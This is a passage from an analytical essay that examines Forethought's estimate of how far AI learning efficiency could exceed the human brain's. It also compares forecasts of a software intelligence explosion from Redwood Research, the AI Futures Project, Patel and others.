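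Sharmake Farah, another commenter, disputed both parts of this. Farah thought Henrich's comparison was unfair because it set carefully selected chimpanzees against fairly average people, and thought the most valuable learning happens between the ages of 2 and 7 and again between 13 and 25. Farah argued that because human evolution hasn't reached an equilibrium, there are probably improvements left to find, and 13 OOMs is plausible, though very uncertain. But this only shows that there is some room beyond the brain, since a species could be out of equilibrium and still be within a factor of ten of the best possible learner.

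The objection about infancy is strong against downward gains. If two of the thirty years can't be shortened, a learner that did everything else instantly would still be only 15 times more efficient than a person. The objection is much weaker against upward gains, which are what Forethought has in mind. Two years of a brain's computation is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a negligible part of a 10^28 FLOP training run. A lab could spend that much compute on an equally slow infancy and still have nearly all of the run left for later learning.

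### Better teaching material

Even when people study the right subject, they mostly learn from mediocre explanations. Forethought notes that people learn much faster when an outstanding communicator has prepared the material carefully. AI systems could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work that no human could do. Forethought estimates that the gain is "at least 3X and plausibly 300X", but gives no calculation for either number.

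There is some evidence that better data can produce such gains, at least for machines. Patel and Han found that six years of progress in public datasets made training small models 12 times more efficient. But that progress started from poorly filtered web pages, and a person's education is already much more selective.

Good material also takes compute to produce. Forethought treats AI-written training data as a way to raise effective compute, so the compute used to write it should count against the gain. Suppose a model with N parameters writes the text for another of the same size, and the lab keeps one token in ten. Writing takes 20N FLOP for every token kept, and training on it takes 6N, so each training token takes 4.3 times as much compute as one that already existed. A 300-fold gain would shrink to about 70-fold, and a 3-fold gain would become a loss. Training several models on the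 same text would reduce the writing compute per model.

In the discussion of the paper, Davidson called the treatment of data one of the biggest weaknesses of this model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. AI systems are unlikely to find another source of data as convenient as the internet. But the internet is poorly suited to teaching real work, so a curriculum aimed at the skills a system most needs might do much better.

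### Algorithms that don't have to suit living tissue

Forethought gives three examples of constraints on the brain's algorithms. Signals travel slowly between distant regions, synapses adjust using only local information, and the brain can't use the same weights in more than one place.

Weight sharing is the easiest of these to put into numbers. A network that detects edges in a 100-by-100-pixel picture, using a detector that covers a 3-by-3 patch, needs only 9 weights if it shares them across all 10,000 positions. Without sharing, it needs a separate detector at each position, or 90,000 weights, and has to train each detector on what happens to appear there. Processing one picture takes 90,000 multiplications either way, so sharing reduces training compute only because the network can learn from fewer pictures.

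Forethought estimates that escaping such constraints would bring a 3- to 100-fold gain, after allowing for the constraints that computer chips impose instead. It says the size of the gain is hard to know.

Current AI systems already have these freedoms. They share weights, they learn by backpropagation, and their size isn't limited by a skull. Yet training GPT-6 Astra took about 1,000 times as much compute as a lifetime of human learning. If freedom from biological constraints makes learning 30 times more efficient, current AI must be 30,000 times less efficient than the brain in other ways.

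Forethought's total therefore depends on engineers being able to combine the two sets of advantages. They would have to find what makes the brain so efficient and make it work in a system that isn't built like a brain. That may well be possible, just as aeroplanes can fly without feathers. But some of the brain's efficiency might depend on the same features that Forethought counts as constraints. For example, if the brain learns quickly because each region learns separately from its own inputs, a system that updates its whole network at once could lose that advantage.

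The other six items on the list concern how efficiently one system learns, but coordination concerns how well AI systems work together once trained. People in a team have to put what they know into words, whereas copies of an AI system could send each other their internal activations directly. Forethought thinks this could make large teams 3 to 10 times more effective. That may be right, and it makes sense to include the gain in a forecast of total research output, but not in a comparison with one person's 10^24 FLOP.

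### What differences between people suggest

Some people learn much faster than others, although their brains are built in nearly the same way. Forethought suggests that combining all the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. It uses a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would add about 30 points, so a gain of 100 points is equivalent to about 10 times as much compute (2^(100/30)). A 3-fold increase, the low end of the range, corresponds to 48 points.

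This is better evidence than most of the list because it comes from real learners. It suggests that small changes to the brain's design can make a noticeable difference without a new principle. But part of the variation may come from larger or more active brains, which would use more compute, so that part wouldn't be a gain in efficiency.

The extrapolation is also long. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a score 100 points above average is 6.7 standard deviations out. In a normal distribution, about one person in 80 billion would score that high, and only about 8 billion people are alive. Nobody has observed such a person, and the benefits of different mutations might stop adding up long before that point.

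The same conversion turns a gain of four OOMs, or 13.3 doublings, into 400 IQ points, and a gain of ten OOMs into 1,000 points. IQ measures people by comparing them with one another, so these figures don't describe anything definite, but they do show how far the upper estimates are from any difference in ability that people have experienced.

### Why 30-fold and not 3 million

Forethought argues that learning algorithms could be better than the brain's because evolution searches blindly and doesn't always find the best solution. For example, giraffes have a nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm also has to fit in the genome, while an AI system could use a much longer and more complicated one. In the extreme case, engineers could write knowledge directly into a program, as AI researchers tried to do before machine learning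 took over, so the program wouldn't have to learn it.

These are good reasons to think that improvements exist, but none of them leads to a range of 3 to 30-fold. Davidson had conceded that the range was a guess to the LessWrong reader who suggested 3 million. The reader also thought the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". Known physical limits, such as Landauer's, hardly constrain how good a learning algorithm can be. It is unclear, for instance, why better data should be worth at most 300-fold rather than three thousand or three million.

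Davidson replied that the item for better algorithms was a category for all other possible improvements. A reviewer had pointed out that there could be some, and leaving them out would have made the estimate too low. Davidson said readers could see roughly where some of the other numbers came from, such as those for undertraining, the small share of relevant data and the variation between people. Davidson called the remaining numbers "particularly untrustworthy" but thought they still carried some information, because the people interviewed thought of several large improvements when they might have thought of none.

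That last point is evidence that the brain isn't the limit, but it is weak evidence about where the limit is, because experts can be right that an improvement exists without knowing how large it is. Of the three estimates that Davidson called more transparent, the one for undertraining is by far the largest and is also the one that fails when tested.

Davidson agreed that the paper probably understated the uncertainty, and added warnings to it, including one that physical constraints and better algorithms could plausibly be worth more than their upper estimates. Davidson also thought a week of research and interviews could substantially improve the estimate of the limit.

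A different reader, commenting on a companion paper that used the February note's figure of 13 orders of magnitude, raised a problem that more interviews wouldn't solve. A better algorithm often reduces the work by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. For example, a simple sorting method takes about n² steps to sort n items, and a good one takes about n log₂ n. The good method is about 50,000 times faster for a million items and 33 million times faster for a billion. If a new learning algorithm were better in this way, 30-fold and 3 million-fold could both be correct for learning tasks of different sizes, so a forecaster would have to say which tasks the number refers to.

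### From 14 OOMs to 10

Multiplying the low ends of the seven ranges gives 10 × 3^6, or about 7,000, which is 4 OOMs. Multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10^13, or 14 OOMs. Forethought reduced the top of the range to 10 OOMs because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might appear under more than one heading.

The paper originally gave the product of the high ends as 12 OOMs. A reader added the exponents (5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1) and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the final figure at 10, so the allowance for double counting grew from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new estimate of how much the items overlap. He said an upper figure of 16 would be reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

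In February, Davidson and colleagues had used the range of 4 to 12 OOMs, citing Davidson's forthcoming work, without deducting anything for double counting. They added this to 5 OOMs for the gap between GPT-6 and the brain, which gave a total of 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. The later total of 6 to 16 OOMs looks similar partly by coincidence, because the allowance for the gap to the brain widened while the allowance for going beyond the brain shrank.

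Some of these gains clearly overlap. A perfect curriculum would leave out irrelevant material, so better data already includes most of the gain from relevance. The mutations that make some people learn faster are themselves improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. Counting only the larger range in each of these pairs lowers the total to between 2.9 and 12 OOMs.

Double counting affects the low end as much as the high end, but Forethought lowered only the high end. Reducing 4 in the same proportion as 14 would give just under 3.

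Multiplying all the low ends or all the high ends also exaggerates the spread, because the total reaches 4 or 14 OOMs only if every guess is off in the same direction. If the seven gains were independent, with each value in a range equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would fall between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs nine times out of ten. But they probably aren't independent, because someone who is too optimistic about one gain is likely to be too optimistic about the others. The ranges themselves could also be wrong.

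The reader who corrected the sum doubted that 14 OOMs was so extreme for the limits of arbitrarily advanced technology. The reader cited the cost of a transistor, which fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted to picking a favourable example. Davidson called it a great example but pointed out that transistors started far behind what evolution had produced, and that the brain's energy efficiency is only about 6 OOMs from Landauer's limit.

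We can't infer much about learning from either comparison. Transistors got cheaper mainly because manufacturers found ways to make them smaller, and nothing in a learning algorithm corresponds to their size. The transistor example does show that one technology can improve by 8 OOMs, given 36 years and a huge industry.

Undertraining makes up a large part of the total. Without it, the other six items multiply to between 2.9 and 9 OOMs. Counting each of the two overlapping pairs as a single gain reduces this to between 1.9 and 7 OOMs, and leaving out coordination, which isn't a gain in learning, reduces it to between 1.4 and 6. Even 1.4 OOMs would put the limit about 25 times beyond the brain, but every number left in the calculation is a guess.

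## How the brain estimate shapes forecasts of total software gains

Forethought estimates that software could improve by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in catching up with the brain and by another 4 to 10 OOMs in going beyond it. Together, these put the effective limit 6 to 16 OOMs away when AI takes over AI research. This total depends on the estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime. If the true figure were 10^26, the limit would be 4 to 14 OOMs away.

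### From OOMs to years of progress

Forethought counts each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year. The limit is therefore 6 to 16 years of progress away at that recent pace, though reaching it could take more or less calendar time.

The 10-fold rate includes growth in hardware, and Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from hardware and half from software. In a software intelligence explosion, all progress has to come from software. At its old pace, software would take two years to produce one year of progress, and 12 to 32 years to reach the limit. Forethought's forecast of three years of progress in one therefore means that software improves as much in that year as it used to in six.

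The conversion assumes that an order of magnitude gained from software is worth as much as one gained from chips, and that orders of magnitude far above human ability add as much as recent ones did. Forethought says this may be too aggressive, because AI may have to use a lot of compute to write its own training data, or too conservative, because new architectures may scale better than old ones.

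The number of years also depends on how fast AI has been improving, which is uncertain. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at 5-fold a year, and Anson Ho's best guess for software is 10-fold. Multiplied together, these give 50-fold growth a year, or 1.7 OOMs, which puts the same limit only 3.5 to 9.4 years of progress away. Forethought isn't quite consistent about the rate. One of its footnotes uses four doublings of effective compute a year, or 16-fold growth, and at that rate 11 years of progress comes to 13 OOMs.

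### How the ceiling slows progress

The ceiling affects the forecast through r, the returns to software research. Forethought assumes that r falls in a straight line as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at r₀, the limit is D OOMs away, and software has improved by x OOMs so far:

r = r₀ × (1 − x/D)

Progress starts to slow once r falls below 1, at x = D × (1 − 1/r₀). With Forethought's median r₀ of 1.2, that happens after one sixth of the distance D.

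| Starting r | Share of the distance covered before progress slows | Limit 6 OOMs away | Limit 11 OOMs away | Limit 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (median) | 17% | 1.0 OOM | 1.8 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |
| 1.7 | 41% | 2.5 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs | 6.6 OOMs |
| 3.6 (top of the range) | 72% | 4.3 OOMs | 7.9 OOMs | 11.6 OOMs |

At the bottom of Forethought's range, r starts at 0.4 and progress slows from the first day, wherever the limit is.

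At the median, moving the limit by 10 OOMs moves the turning point by less than 2 OOMs and hardly changes the speed of progress. Forethought assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel makes progress about 23% faster. With that assumption and four doublings a year, a run that starts at r = 1.2 reaches a top speed only 10 to 24% above its starting speed, depending on which of the three limits applies. A run that starts at r = 3.6 speeds up about 7-fold with the nearest limit, 30-fold with the middle one and 140-fold with the furthest. The distance to the limit therefore matters much more when returns to research start high.

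The straight-line decline in returns is a guess, and Forethought thinks it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if further improvements need huge experiments. Or they might hold steady until software is within an OOM of the limit, in which case a run starting at r = 1.2 would keep accelerating for 5, 10 or 15 OOMs instead of 1, 1.8 or 2.7. The assumption about how returns decline makes more difference than the location of the limit.

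The ceiling also affects the starting value of r. Forethought estimates that r is about 1.7 today. It assumes that software is about 10 OOMs from the limit, so r falls by 0.17 for each OOM of improvement. About 3 OOMs of improvement by 2030 would lower r by 0.5, to 1.2.

These numbers don't fit the rest of the model. If the limit is 10 OOMs away today and software uses up 3 of them before AI takes over research, 7 remain, but Forethought's median is 11. For 11 to remain, the limit must be 14 OOMs away today, and r would start at 1.7 × 11/14, or about 1.3. By the same reasoning, r would start at 1.1 if 6 OOMs remained and at 1.4 if 16 did. With 6, 11 or 16 OOMs remaining, progress would begin to slow after 0.7, 2.8 or 4.8 OOMs respectively.

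So a distant limit gives software both more room to improve and better returns at the start. Forethought's simulation leaves out this connection because it draws the starting r (r₀) and the distance to the limit separately. The connection also makes the brain estimate more important. Suppose a human lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, which brings the limit 2 OOMs closer. Progress then starts to slow 0.3 OOMs sooner if r₀ is fixed at 1.2, and 0.8 OOMs sooner if r₀ depends on the distance.

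### Moving the ceiling

Forethought ran its model many times with inputs drawn from its ranges. AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years' worth in 18%.

After a reader questioned the upper bound, Davidson reran the model with that bound raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond the brain's learning efficiency, which put the limit on software improvement 6 to 22 OOMs away in total. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 15%. The chance of more than fifteen years of progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

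In Forethought's median case, software improves eight times faster as soon as AI takes over the research. Even without further acceleration, that gives eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of AI progress. Three years of AI progress requires 3 OOMs of software improvement, and every limit in the simulation is at least 6 OOMs away, so the limits never rule it out. Ten years requires 10 OOMs. Forethought treats all distances in its range as equally likely, so 40% of its original runs could not have produced ten years of progress, however fast software improved. With the higher bound, that share falls to 25%.

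For the same reason, Forethought partly assumes one of its main conclusions, that AI progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major paradigm change. Thirty years of progress in one year would take 30 OOMs, and the model never allows more than 16.

Davidson tested only a higher limit, but a lower one would cast doubt on the more modest forecast. Leaving out the weakest items in Forethought's list puts the limit as little as 1.4 OOMs beyond the brain. GPT-6 Astra is about 3 OOMs short of the brain, so if AI research became fully automated with software of that quality, the limit would be 4.4 OOMs away. Three years of progress would cover two-thirds of that distance and lower r from 1.2 to about 0.4.

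Forethought also tried starting the simulation with today's AI, which speeds up research gradually. For this version, Forethought moved the limit to between 9 and 19 orders of magnitude away and raised the median r to 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. Because both inputs changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from the more distant limit.

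### Forecasts that don't start from the brain

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were much more sceptical in 2025. According to Forethought, they doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than about 1 OOM of algorithmic progress. Someone can believe this and still think the limit is very far away. In Forethought's own model, acceleration ends after 1 OOM if r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 6 OOMs away, and it never begins if r starts below 1.

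Erdil has not fully adopted the opposing view since then. In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research expects a lot more. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, his median estimate is about 6 OOMs of software progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He thinks effective compute has grown 15-fold a year, so this would be about five years of progress at that rate. He bases the estimate on how much faster automated research would go than human research did, so it doesn't depend on a figure for the brain.

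If the limit were exactly 6 OOMs away, r in Forethought's model would be close to zero as software approached it, and the final doublings would take far too long to fit into a year. A median forecast of 6 OOMs in a year therefore makes sense only if the limit is probably well beyond 6.

Greenblatt instead uses the brain to estimate the effect of each OOM. He guesses that one OOM could allow three times as many copies of an AI system, running 1.25 times as fast, and raise their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured among people in a profession. Suppose a company starts with 20,000 copies that each match one of the ten best AI researchers and think 50 times as fast. By his estimate, after 6 OOMs it would have 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about 6 standard deviations above the best people.

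Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM comes mainly from comparing AI models. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests a larger gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM. Forethought's rule that doubling lifetime compute adds 30 IQ points implies 6.6 standard deviations per OOM. Greenblatt's figure is lower partly because he allocates some of each OOM to extra copies and speed. Over 10 OOMs, his rule gives 12 standard deviations and Forethought's gives 66, so two forecasters who agree on the ceiling could still expect very different AI systems.

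The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has moved furthest from basing its forecasts on the brain. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff had followed Cotra in using the brain to estimate the compute needed to train human-level AI. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a model that instead extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. Its developers thought such trends had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

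Their model has a ceiling, since its final stage levels off at the limits of intelligence. Before that, the outcome depends mostly on whether AI systems improve at choosing research directions faster than good ideas become harder to find. In some runs, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence in months. In others, the rapid improvement dies out, and AI needs more chips to improve further.

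In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

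For one of their main methods, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing inputs and discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate. They didn't need a new estimate of the ceiling. METR's evidence is about how fast software is improving now, so it can move the forecast start of an explosion earlier, but it is weak evidence about where the explosion would end.

The table below puts the forecasts on one scale, assuming, as Forethought does, that software is 4 OOMs short of the brain when AI takes over AI research. The row for *AI 2027* uses Forethought's rough conversion of that scenario into years of progress.

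| Forecast | Software gain | Time | Position relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | At most about 1 OOM | While the explosion lasts | 3 OOMs short |
| Forethought, about 60% likely | At least 3 OOMs | 1 year | At most 1 OOM short |
| Redwood Research, median | 6 OOMs | 1 year | 2 OOMs beyond |
| *AI 2027* | 10 OOMs | 13 months | 6 OOMs beyond |
| Forethought, about 20% likely | At least 10 OOMs | 1 year | At least 6 OOMs beyond |

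If the brain estimate is right, software would have to become far more efficient than the brain for the larger forecasts to come true, including forecasts that weren't based on the brain. The comparison with human learning supports only the first 4 OOMs. Support for the rest has to come from something like Forethought's list of possible gains beyond the brain, most of which are guesses.

### Whether inefficient AI can find a more efficient way to learn

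All of the larger forecasts also assume that AI systems that learn inefficiently can discover how to learn efficiently. In June 2026, Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* described this as the AI companies' plan. They would first automate AI research, then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Patel left open whether that would work.

Patel saw inefficient training as less of an obstacle to automating common office tasks, because a company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Spreading the cost doesn't help with research that nobody has done before, because a company can't collect examples of it in advance.

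In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was much of the reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was still very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

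Patel thinks this sort of ability matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a long list of proofs may not help them much. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can measure. He also argues that many advances come from persistence and from combining known ideas. One of his examples is the Transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, since researchers already knew attention was useful.

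Patel's argument is good evidence that AI can find many improvements of the kind researchers already make. It is weaker evidence that AI will find a learning method as efficient as the brain's, since human researchers, who learn efficiently themselves, have looked for one for decades without success. Still, a process doesn't have to learn efficiently to find such a method. Evolution produced the brain by blind trial and error, although Cotra estimates that this took 10^41 FLOP.

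This kind of search needs a measure of success. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measuring how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. He also suggests testing whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining measures that a system can't satisfy by cheating. For example, the best models now learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 about as quickly as people do, but they still need vastly more text than a person to learn a language. A company that optimised only for new games might close the gap with people in games but leave most other gaps open.

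Patel answers that improvements in learning algorithms tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Forethought makes the same argument in its 2026 article on data bottlenecks. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method.

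Forethought expects poor data efficiency to slow the early part of an explosion. Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts and programs that discuss or use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such examples will exist yet, and a model that needs many examples will be slow to learn how to use it. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. It argues that every new method would cause roughly the same delay, so progress would still accelerate if it would have done so without the tax. It makes the same argument about a second delay, which begins when AI surpasses human experts and can no longer get better training data from them. Forethought suggests that this delay might make every step take 50% longer.

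Even a constant delay of that size could change the headline forecast. If it applied from the start, it would cut the initial software speed-up from 8-fold to 5.3-fold. Before any acceleration, that would give 2.7 years of progress in a year, just under the three years that Forethought thinks probable. The paradigm tax might also vary between new methods. It would shrink if AI became more data-efficient early on, and grow if each new method had less in common with what people have written.

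*beliefs and position mid 2026*, a LessWrong post, gives a different reason for the delay. It argues that AI could fully automate the training of its successors and still improve slowly, because current models acquire deep new skills only when developers release a new version, every few weeks or months. Thinking 100 times faster than a person does little for a model's learning if it has to wait for the next training run.

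*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a better learning algorithm might not make up for a lack of practice data. Most skills take practice, and for many jobs the data that a model would need to practise on doesn't exist. Simulations may not provide that data, because automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand.

Forethought replies that a learner as efficient as a person would need only as much data as a person does, which companies could collect in a few months. The quantities are plausible, since a thousand workers who each recorded one 40-hour week would produce 40,000 hours of material, more than the roughly 34,000 hours that an expert spends on school, university and early work. But watching other people work isn't the same as practising, and some jobs give feedback only after months or years. A surgeon may wait a long time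 to learn whether an operation worked, and an AI system would have to wait just as long, however efficiently it learned from the result.

Patel doesn't think that current AI is close to general competence. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out just over six years apart, so at 10-fold a year this is about 6 OOMs of effective compute. If hardware stayed fixed, software would have to supply all 6 OOMs, which would match Greenblatt's median and reach the nearest limit in Forethought's range.
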